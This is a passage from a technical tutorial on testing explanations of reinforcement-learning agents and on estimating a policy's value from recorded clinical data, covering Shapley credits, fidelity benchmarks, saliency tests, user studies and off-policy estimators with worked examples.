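Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The route to the left is just as short, so the return is 8 either way. The second sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. Turning left there gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1.

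Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so the two features always get equal credit. If the car knows neither, it turns each way with probability 0.5, and the predicted return is 8.5. The formula then gives each feature these credits:

| Junction | Action taken | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

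At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return. An engineer would be wrong to conclude from the 0.25 that the car needs the sign to do well.

A feature can also matter only for the prediction. In a small grid in Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the agent goes north from every cell, so knowing its coordinates changes neither its action nor its return. However, the return is 8 from one row and 9 from the next, and the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the predicted return in the first row. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a square can matter for the action but not for the prediction. An optimal agent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every position and no square gets any credit for it, not even the two whose marks mean the agent must block.

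The credits also depend on how the calculation treats missing information. If the car's program reads only the direction, the distance still gets half the credit for the action, because it identifies the junction just as well. Another approach fills in the missing feature with a value drawn independently from other states. The unused distance then gets no credit, but the calculation depends on what the program would do at a sign that says "right, 2 miles", which doesn't exist.

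For a given value function v, which assigns a value to each set of inputs, Shapley values are the only credits that satisfy a certain set of fairness conditions. Defining v by averaging over matching states is suited to finding which information is enough to predict the action. To find which inputs the program uses, independent replacement is more suitable, as long as the program's outputs for impossible inputs are meaningful.

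### Estimating the credits from old data

The exact calculation needs v for every one of the 2ⁿ sets of features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the credits instead. One network receives a state with some features hidden and predicts the agent's action probabilities. Many states look the same with those features hidden, so its best prediction is their average, which is v(C). A second network outputs the credits, and training minimises

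(v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the features in C and ∅ means that no features are known.

The method was checked on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where the exact credits could be calculated. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, although errors in the first network carried over to the second. Training also converged on the largest version, which had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but the exact credits could not be calculated there. A low training error shows only that the second network is consistent with the first.

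The averages in v(C) should cover the states that the current agent visits. If the agent can't collect new data, the method reuses records from earlier versions of the agent and multiplies each record's contribution to the loss by

π(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where a is the recorded action. If the old version went right with probability 0.5 and the current one does so with probability 0.9, a record of going right counts 1.8 times and a record of going left counts 0.2 times. In the small Mastermind game this reduced the error, but fresh data reduced it further.

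These weights don't correct the main problem, which is that the old and current agents visit different states. In the example, the current agent reaches the state on the right 90% of the time, but the old records contain it only 50% of the time. Those records should count 1.8 times because of the action that led there, but the formula weights them by the action taken afterwards. If the old version had some chance of taking every action, the weights in each state average to 1 (here 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so with enough data they leave the mix of states unchanged. The improvement in Mastermind may therefore depend on the particular records, and an evaluator shouldn't rely on it elsewhere. Correcting the mix of states requires weights that also cover the earlier actions in the episode.

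### Hiding and disturbing features

If a feature is important to a decision, hiding it should often change the decision. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a set of standard tests on this idea:

- AIM is how often the agent's action stays the same after the k most important features are replaced with a fixed value, such as zero. Lower is better.
- AUM is the same figure for the k least important features. Higher is better.
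- PGI is the average change in the network's output, |f(x) − f(x′)|, after adding a little random noise to the k most important features. Higher is better.
- PGU is the same figure for the k least important features. Lower is better.
- RIS is the largest relative change in the importance scores, divided by the relative change in the input, when the input changes slightly. Lower means that the explanation is more stable.

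The first four combine the results for different values of k. Xiong and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on four tasks with numerical inputs, and five of those methods on two Atari games. The table below gives some results for the cart task. TabularSHAP fits a large collection of decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and calculates Shapley values for the trees. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature between a baseline input and the real one. TabularLIME and SARFA change the input and see how the output changes.

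| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |

The two kinds of test gave conflicting results for TabularSHAP. It did best when features were hidden, but adding noise to the features it rated important changed the output less than adding noise to those it rated unimportant. TabularLIME showed the opposite pattern. Xiong and colleagues attribute the conflict to the imprecision of tests that use noise. The tests may also measure different things, since hiding a feature by setting it to zero can be a large change, whereas adding a little noise shows only how sensitive the network is near the original input.

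Two details make the rankings less reliable. First, some methods give negative scores, so Xiong and colleagues ranked features once by score and once by absolute score, then kept the better result. Methods with only positive scores, such as SARFA, did not benefit from this. Second, in the game Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For six of the seven methods, hiding the important features in this game left the action unchanged more often than hiding the unimportant ones.

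All the fidelity measures compare the network's outputs before and after a change, so they can't show whether a feature affects the return. For example, a feature that determines which of two equally short routes the car takes would pass these tests.

A more basic problem is that hiding a feature can create an input the environment would never produce. In LunarLander, two of the inputs record whether each leg is touching the ground. Setting them to zero after a landing describes a craft that rests on the surface without touching it. If the agent's action then changes, the features may be important, or the network may be responding badly to an input unlike any in its training. Setting a feature to zero can mislead even when the resulting input is possible. In the cart task, a pole angle of zero means that the pole is upright, not that its angle is unknown.

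The evaluator can avoid impossible inputs by taking the replacement values from recorded states that match on the features left unchanged. This works well when there are few states, but exact matches are rare with continuous inputs, so the evaluator has to decide how similar states must be to count as a match.

### Changing the game itself

With a simulator, the evaluator can change the situation and let the environment produce the new input. Atrey, Clary and Jensen did this in their 2020 paper *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to test claims that other researchers had drawn from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. They tested three types of map on agents that played Breakout and Amidar, using versions of these Atari games whose internal state they could edit.

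In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the player score quickly by hitting bricks from behind. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and researchers had inferred that agents learn to aim for it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall from left to right, and the highlighting did not reliably move with the tunnel.

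In Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score display, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its movements. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in several ways while the game continued. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the maps stayed similar, so they didn't show how much the display affected the agent. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent, but that testing those hypotheses takes a separate experiment.

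Editing the game can still produce inputs that are unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that has only seen its score rise may behave strangely when the score falls, even though the rest of the picture is normal. Smaller edits give clearer evidence because they lead to situations that also occur in ordinary play.

The evaluator also has to measure the quantity that the explanation is about. Suppose an explanation attributes a push in the cart task to the pole's angular velocity. The evaluator can set the simulator to a range of angular velocities, keep the other three state variables fixed, and record the agent's push each time. To test a claim about return, the evaluator has to let each episode continue and compare the total rewards.

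### Replacing actions at important steps

Other methods score time steps instead of features. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two. EDGE (2021) fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to complete episodes to relate the states in each episode to its final reward. StateMask (2023), which all three survey authors helped develop, trains a second network that either keeps the agent's action at each step or replaces it with a random one. This network learns to affect the final reward as little as possible, and the steps where it keeps the agent's action are considered critical.

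Researchers test both methods by replacing the agent's actions at the critical steps and measuring

loss = J(agent) − J(agent with random actions at the named steps).

A large loss counts as evidence that the method found the right steps. Replacing actions at the unimportant steps should cause only a small loss. Since replacing more actions usually does more harm, a common adjustment is

score = log(loss / largest possible loss) − log(k / T),

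where k of the episode's T steps were replaced. The score is 0 if random actions at 10% of the steps cause 10% of the largest possible loss, and it is higher if they cause more.

Cheng and colleagues report that interfering with just 10% of the steps can greatly reduce an agent's reward, and that attacks do more damage when they use explanations with higher fidelity. The second finding is less informative because fidelity here means the damage done by interfering at those steps. StateMask also learns by inserting random actions, so a test that does the same favors it. Using a different replacement, such as the agent's second-choice action, would make the test more independent of StateMask's training.

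There is a deeper problem with the test, which is that a large loss may have little to do with the explanation. In the cart task, a policy that pushes at random keeps the pole up for about 22 steps on average. Suppose an agent has the pole well balanced throughout a 500-step episode, and the evaluator replaces 50 pushes in a row with random ones:

| Random pushes begin at | Typical return | Loss | Adjusted score |
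|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 72 | 428 | 2.15 |
| Step 400 | 422 | 78 | 0.44 |

The pole nearly always falls in both cases, because the random pushes lead to states that the agent would never have entered. The first 50 steps look far more important only because an early fall cuts off more of the episode. An explanation method could do well on this test by always naming early steps. In a game where all the reward comes at the end, the test may instead favor late steps, because the agent has less time to recover from a late mistake.

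Fragile moments also score highly, regardless of what caused the result. In the earlier example of the narrow road between cliffs, the safer road is worth only 10 points less to the agent, so a random choice at the fork loses 5 points on average. But a random turn of the wheel on the narrow road could lose nearly everything. Like the earlier single-action tests, this test points to the slip rather than the choice of road.

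A random replacement is sometimes the same as the agent's own action. This happens half the time when there are two actions to choose from, but only about 6% of the time when there are 18. Losses from different tasks are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluator reports how many actions changed.

### Controls for removal tests

To find out whether an explanation adds anything, the evaluator needs to know how much damage the same interference does at other steps:

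1. Take the steps that the explanation names in one episode. Note how many there are, when they occur, and whether they are consecutive.
2. Draw 99 comparison sets with the same number of steps, the same spacing and roughly the same timing.
3. Replace the actions in each set, using the same random seeds for events in the environment.
4. Compare the loss from the named steps with the losses from the comparison sets.
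5. Repeat for many episodes, and calculate the interval by resampling whole episodes.

If the named steps were no more important than the others, they would cause the largest of the 100 losses only 1% of the time. In the cart example, a named window at step 50 might produce a loss of 428 points, while its matched windows produce an average loss of 425. The explanation then deserves credit only for the 3-point difference.

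Matching for time doesn't control for fragile moments, so the evaluator can add a simple baseline, such as ranking steps by the weight VIPER would give them. An explanation method that can't beat this baseline may only be finding critical states. Running the method on an untrained agent is also useful. If it selects nearly the same steps, its output depends more on the task than on what the agent has learned.

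Repairing a failure tests a stronger claim than causing one, because it requires showing that the agent could have done better at a step, rather than only that it could have done worse. EDGE does this by taking episodes the agent lost, trying random actions at the steps the explanation identifies, and storing any actions that turn the loss into a win. The control is to make the same number of attempts at matched steps, since enough random attempts might find a winning action almost anywhere.

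Removal tests for features need similar controls. The evaluator can hide the same number of randomly chosen features, or hide the top features from a ranking that is the same in every state. If the fixed ranking does as well as the explanation, the explanation may identify features that matter in general without explaining the particular decision.

### Tests on people

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be no use to the person reading it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on asking people whether they understood an explanation or felt confident. They recommend giving people tasks with answers that researchers can check:

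| Task | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | People may guess it easily, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
| Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Say what change in the situation would change the action | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
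| Work with the agent on a task | A team may do well without any explanation |

The task also limits which explanations researchers can test. An explanation that states the agent's next action would give away the answer to the first task. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or using what they already know.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the second task with 100 participants in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a position from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for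 each of four types of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Description and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
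| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

A set of 400 independent guesses would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of tests, so there is no clear evidence that the last two explanations helped. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did far worse with the description. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time.

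The averages include some answers that were easy to get right. With the chart of expected rewards, participants correctly identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but their accuracy was close to chance for the other agents. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign. With the description of the next action, participants correctly identified the agent that tried to survive 46.5% of the time. But they chose that goal 36% of the time with this explanation, whichever agent they saw, so they would often have been right about it without learning anything. The saliency maps seem to have misled people, since the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

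The study had no group without an explanation, although the description of the next action comes close to the kind of baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest. The study also can't show why the videos worked. They may have helped because they resembled the position in the question, or just because people saw the agent play. Showing another group a randomly chosen video of the same agent would distinguish between these possibilities. The questions used only 20 positions from one game, so more participants would not show whether the results hold for other positions or tasks.

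The poor result for saliency maps is also weaker evidence against them than it appears. SARFA explains the next action, and an accurate explanation of one action may not reveal a long-term goal. A fairer test of SARFA would be whether people can predict how the action would change if the position changed.

The correct answer in this study was the reward used in training, but an agent doesn't always learn to pursue that reward well. Towers and colleagues saw agents make moves that didn't suit their goals. If an agent trained to survive often runs into ghosts, a faithful explanation of its behaviour could lead a careful participant to choose the wrong goal. An evaluator can allow for this by measuring each agent's return under all four rewards and excluding any agent that doesn't clearly outperform the others at its own goal.

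## Judging a policy from recorded data

Doctors can't put an untested student policy in charge of patients to measure its return. They usually have only records of what clinicians observed, which treatments they chose and what happened afterwards. The recorded policy is the way those clinicians chose treatments. Off-policy evaluation uses the records to estimate the return of a policy that the clinicians didn't follow.

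### Matching what clinicians did

The easiest thing to measure from records is how well a student predicts the clinicians' actions. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) measured this for a tree with a memory. At each visit the tree outputs a predicted action and a few numbers that summarise the patient's history, and those numbers become part of its input at the next visit. They compared it with a static tree, which receives only the current visit's data, and with a neural network that has a memory.

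| Records | Action to predict | Static tree | POETREE | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,625 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease | Ordering an MRI scan | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 4,222 intensive-care patients | Prescribing antibiotics | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 simulated patients | Giving a treatment | Not reported | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Each of these scores is the chance that the model gives the action a higher probability at a random visit where the clinician took it than at a random visit where the clinician didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

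Like the cart agent that remembered earlier readings, the clinicians use history that a static tree doesn't receive. The simulated doctor treats anyone who tested positive at any of the last three visits. In the Alzheimer's records, doctors had little reason to order more scans once they had confirmed dementia. Memory may not explain the whole improvement, because POETREE also splits patients differently from the static tree. But the network with memory did about as well as POETREE.

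None of these scores measures whether patients did well, because the method uses no data on outcomes. In 8.4% of visits in the Alzheimer's records, POETREE was 90% certain that the doctor would order a scan, but the doctor did not. The doctor may have made a mistake or known something that was not in the records.

Comparing patients whose treatment did and didn't match a policy's advice can also mislead. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a policy for treating sepsis, learned from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The death rate was lowest when the doses given matched the policy's advice, and it rose as the gap widened. But the same pattern appeared for a policy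 of random doses and for a policy of never treating anyone. Clinicians give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die, and most of the doses the policies recommended were small, so the patients with large gaps were mostly the sickest.

In OVISS, a 2025 study of when to give the drug vasopressin in septic shock, the learned rule would give the drug to 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice, according to Lesnick. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81. The adjustment makes this better evidence than the sepsis curves, but it can't account for unrecorded differences. Lesnick didn't consider the study a reason to change practice yet. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care director, cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that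 it doesn't show reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling reuses the recorded outcomes, but gives more weight to episodes that the student would have been likely to produce. At each step, the ratio

ρₜ = π_student(aₜ | sₜ) / π_recorded(aₜ | sₜ)

compares the two policies' probabilities of taking the recorded action. The weight up to step t is the product wₜ = ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ, and w without a subscript is the product over the whole episode. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the main versions, where the outer sums run over n episodes:

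- whole-episode: (1/n) Σ w G
- per-step: (1/n) Σ Σₜ γᵗ wₜ rₜ
- weighted: Σ w G / Σ w

The per-step version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. The whole-episode and per-step estimates are right on average under three conditions: the evaluator knows the recorded policy's probabilities, that policy has some chance of taking every action the student would take, and nobody used the same episodes to build the student. In medicine the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities, so the first condition holds only roughly.

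Suppose a deterministic student chooses an action that the clinicians take with probability 0.9 at every step. An episode's weight becomes zero as soon as one recorded action differs from the student's. Out of 10,000 episodes, this leaves:

| Steps | Usable episodes, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,905 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1,216 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 52 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.27 | about 37,600 |

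At 100 steps, there is a 77% chance that no episode is usable, in which case the whole-episode estimate is zero however good the student is. If one episode is usable and its return is 100, the estimate is 376, even if 100 is the highest possible return.

Delayed rewards make this worse. If every step earns a reward, the per-step version can estimate the fifth reward from about 5,905 episodes, even though few of them match to the end. If the only reward is for survival at the end, every earlier term is zero, and the per-step version needs the full product of ratios, just as the whole-episode version does.

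Weighted importance sampling can't produce an estimate outside the range of the recorded returns, and its estimates usually vary much less than those of ordinary importance sampling. But it is biased when the sample is small. For example, if only one episode has any weight, the estimate is that episode's return.

### How many patients the estimate uses

The effective sample size shows how far a few episodes dominate:

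ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. For example, in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a random policy had an ESS of 1.0 on 500 patients because one patient had almost 99% of the total weight. The ESS is separate from the earlier correction for correlated time steps.

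Gottesman and colleagues more simply counted the patients with nonzero weight. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because shorter stays have fewer decisions to match. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

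In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) built readable policies with this problem in mind. They fitted decision trees to clinicians' choices, then made policies that use only the most common treatments in each leaf. The table shows some of their results for sepsis, where the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. The estimates are weighted and come from 50 random splits of the data, each with 2,297 test patients.

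| Policy | Estimated return | Middle half of estimates | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64.1 |
| Random choice among the three most common, favouring the commoner ones | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 628.9 |
| DQN | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate, but this is an effect of the tiny sample. About 86% of the patients survived, so an estimate that depends on one or two of them will usually be close to 100. (Matsson and colleagues label these figures as averages, but 97.9 must be a median, because a quarter of the estimates were below 59.7 and none could exceed 100.)

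The policy that chooses among three treatments has much better support, and its estimate is slightly above the clinicians'. The splits reuse the same patients, though, so the spread of estimates across them isn't a confidence interval for new patients. A policy that stays close to current practice is easier to evaluate but has less room to improve on it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) makes this trade-off explicit by selecting policies for both a high estimated return and a high effective sample size (ESS).

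### Estimating action values from records

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the long product of weights by learning the student's action values from single steps:

1. Start with Q̂₀(s, a) = 0 for every state and action.
2. For each recorded step, compute the target y = r + γ Σ π_student(a′ | s′) Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, a′), summed over the possible next actions a′.
3. Fit a new function Q̂ₖ(s, a) to the targets by regression.
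4. Repeat until the values settle, then average the student's value over the recorded starting states.

The evaluator can still use the rest of an episode after the clinicians depart from the student's choices, because the target is computed as if the student chooses the next action. But the fitted function must be accurate for the student's actions, including those that clinicians rarely took. If it is too simple or extrapolates badly, errors in one round of targets carry over to the next, and the evaluator cannot easily measure them from the records.

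Doubly robust estimation uses importance weights to correct the fitted values:

(1/n) Σ [V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ wₜ (rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))],

where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the student's actions. The last bracket is the error in the fitted value at step t. Suppose the weight is 8.2, the final reward is 100 and the fitted value was 95. Importance sampling adds 820 to its sum for this reward, while the doubly robust correction adds only 41.

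With enough data, the doubly robust estimate is right if either the weights or the fitted values are right. It can fail if both are wrong, and very large weights still make it noisy. Jiang and Li show that even perfect action values don't remove the noise from random rewards and transitions.

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators on eight tasks where they could also run the policy to find its true return. No estimator was best in every condition. A hybrid of fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and importance weighting came within 10% of the best in 30% of conditions, FQE alone in 24%, and the best pure importance-sampling method in 5%. Long episodes made every method less accurate, especially methods that use weights. These methods could also do worse than simple fitted values if the estimate of the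 recorded policy was poor.

Whichever estimator they use, researchers should evaluate the student on different patients from those used to build and select it. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), which deals with single decisions, found that estimates were too optimistic when the same sample was used for both purposes. Splitting the data only to fit the estimator's own models didn't solve this.

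### Treatments nobody gave

No estimator can determine from the records how a treatment works in patients who never received it. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option that had rarely been tried in such patients.

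*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating one policy requires records that cover only the path this policy would follow, not every possible treatment. A decision tree makes this coverage easier to check, because the evaluator can count how many recorded patients in each leaf received that leaf's treatment. The evaluator can also check the average importance weight, which should be close to 1. A value far below 1 suggests that the student often chooses actions missing from the records.

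Where coverage is poor, the estimates can be optimistic enough to make unsafe policies look safe. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) used several estimators to decide which policies were safe to deploy, in tests on recommendation systems where the true returns were available. All of the unsafe policies passed when the estimates were based only on fitted values, and almost half passed with doubly robust estimates.

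### Causes nobody recorded

Clinicians may choose a treatment because of something that also affects the outcome but isn't in the records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists such factors, including whether clinicians had controlled the source of the infection, which antibiotics they chose, and how they judged the patient.

Suppose half of a group of patients are severely ill, which clinicians can see at the bedside but don't record:

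| | Mild illness | Severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive the drug | 10% | 90% |
| Death rate with the drug | 8% | 40% |
| Death rate without it | 10% | 50% |

The drug helps both groups. Treating everyone would lead to a death rate of 24%, and treating no one to a rate of 30%. But in the records, 36.8% of treated patients die and only 14% of untreated ones do, because most of the treated patients were severely ill. Since severity is missing from the records, importance sampling estimates the policies' death rates as 36.8% and 14%, and wrongly ranks treating no one as better. The effective sample size for each policy is half the number of patients, which looks excellent, but more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

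Something similar probably happened in the sepsis data. One weighted estimator ranked the policy of never treating anyone highest among those Gottesman and colleagues tested, because it used only patients who had received neither drug, and those patients were at lower risk.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows that a positive result can be fragile even with many patients. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients, each with two decisions about drugs that prevent clots. The ESS for importance sampling was only 0.21% of the number of patients, so Rhee relied on FQE. A learned policy seemed to outperform the physicians by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002), or about 6% of one point on a seven-level disability scale. By a standard sensitivity measure, only a very strong unrecorded cause could have explained this gain. Rhee then used a model to predict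 each patient's reward from their condition on arrival and subtracted that prediction from the actual reward. With this adjustment, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

Rhee concludes that the original reward had mixed the effects of initial severity and treatment. But for a fixed policy, subtracting a number that depends only on the patient's condition on arrival can't change the true difference from the physicians, because both policies start with the same patients. The drop may therefore reflect errors in FQE. It may also have come from Rhee removing separate terms for death and good recovery from the reward and, apparently, training a new policy on the result. Either way, the original gain was too fragile to justify changing treatment.

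### Testing in a learned simulator

The evaluator can also fit a model of the environment to the records and run the student in it for as many complete episodes as needed. *EHR-MPC* (2026) tests sepsis policies both in a learned patient simulator and by weighted importance sampling. It notes that the weighted estimates vary greatly when a policy differs from the clinicians', while the simulated results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

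That dependence can seriously distort an estimate. Gottesman and colleagues' fitted model estimated the learned policy's return at about 70. With their rewards and discounting, a return that high would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall by about half.

A model is especially likely to be wrong about states that only a better policy would reach. In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, Plotzki and Peitz (2026) studied a layer of fluid that circulates in rolling cells when heated from below. A policy controls 12 heaters under the fluid and is trained to reduce the Nusselt number, the ratio of the heat flow to what it would be if the fluid were still. They fitted one model to 3,300 episodes of random heating and updated another with data from a policy as it improved. They trained policies in each model,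 then tested the policies in a full physical simulation.

| How they trained the policy | Nusselt number (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No control | 4.00 |
| In the model of random heating | 3.31 |
| In the updated model | 2.97 |
| In the full simulation | 2.74 |

The trained policies learned to merge the fluid's four cells into two. Random heating rarely produces two cells, so the model fitted to data from random heating couldn't predict what happens in two-cell states. The updated model could, although it was less accurate for the four-cell states at the start.

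Plotzki and Peitz used these models for training, but an evaluator would face the same problem, because the model of random heating is unreliable in exactly the states that a successful policy reaches. They improved the model by collecting data while the new policy was in control, which a hospital can't do with an untested student policy.

An evaluator can still check for problems. Running the clinicians' policy in the model should reproduce the recorded outcomes, although a match doesn't show that the model predicts the student's outcomes accurately. The evaluator should also report how often the student's simulated patients reach states unlike any in the records. If researchers trained the student in a model, they should test it in a separately fitted one, because the student may have learned to exploit the original model's errors.

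### What records alone can support

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The student predicts clinicians' actions | Agreement on patients kept out of training, using the history that clinicians had | Whether those actions were good |
| The student predicts the agent's actions in recorded states | The agent's action in each of those states | Agreement in states that either policy would reach by itself |
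| The student has a certain expected return | Coverage along its path, a sufficient ESS, separate evaluation patients, and similar results from different estimators | Whether the records contain every shared cause of treatment and outcome |
| The student may be better than current practice | An interval for the difference that excludes zero, and a result that survives changes to the state, the reward and assumptions about unrecorded causes | Whether it would help new patients, which needs a prospective trial |
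| The student rarely causes a certain harm | Enough matching patients to limit the rate: if 25 match and none is harmed, the 95% limit is still about 11% | Rarer harms, and harms in patients unlike those who match |
| The student does well with treatments that no similar patient received | Records can't support this claim | The outcome of those treatments |
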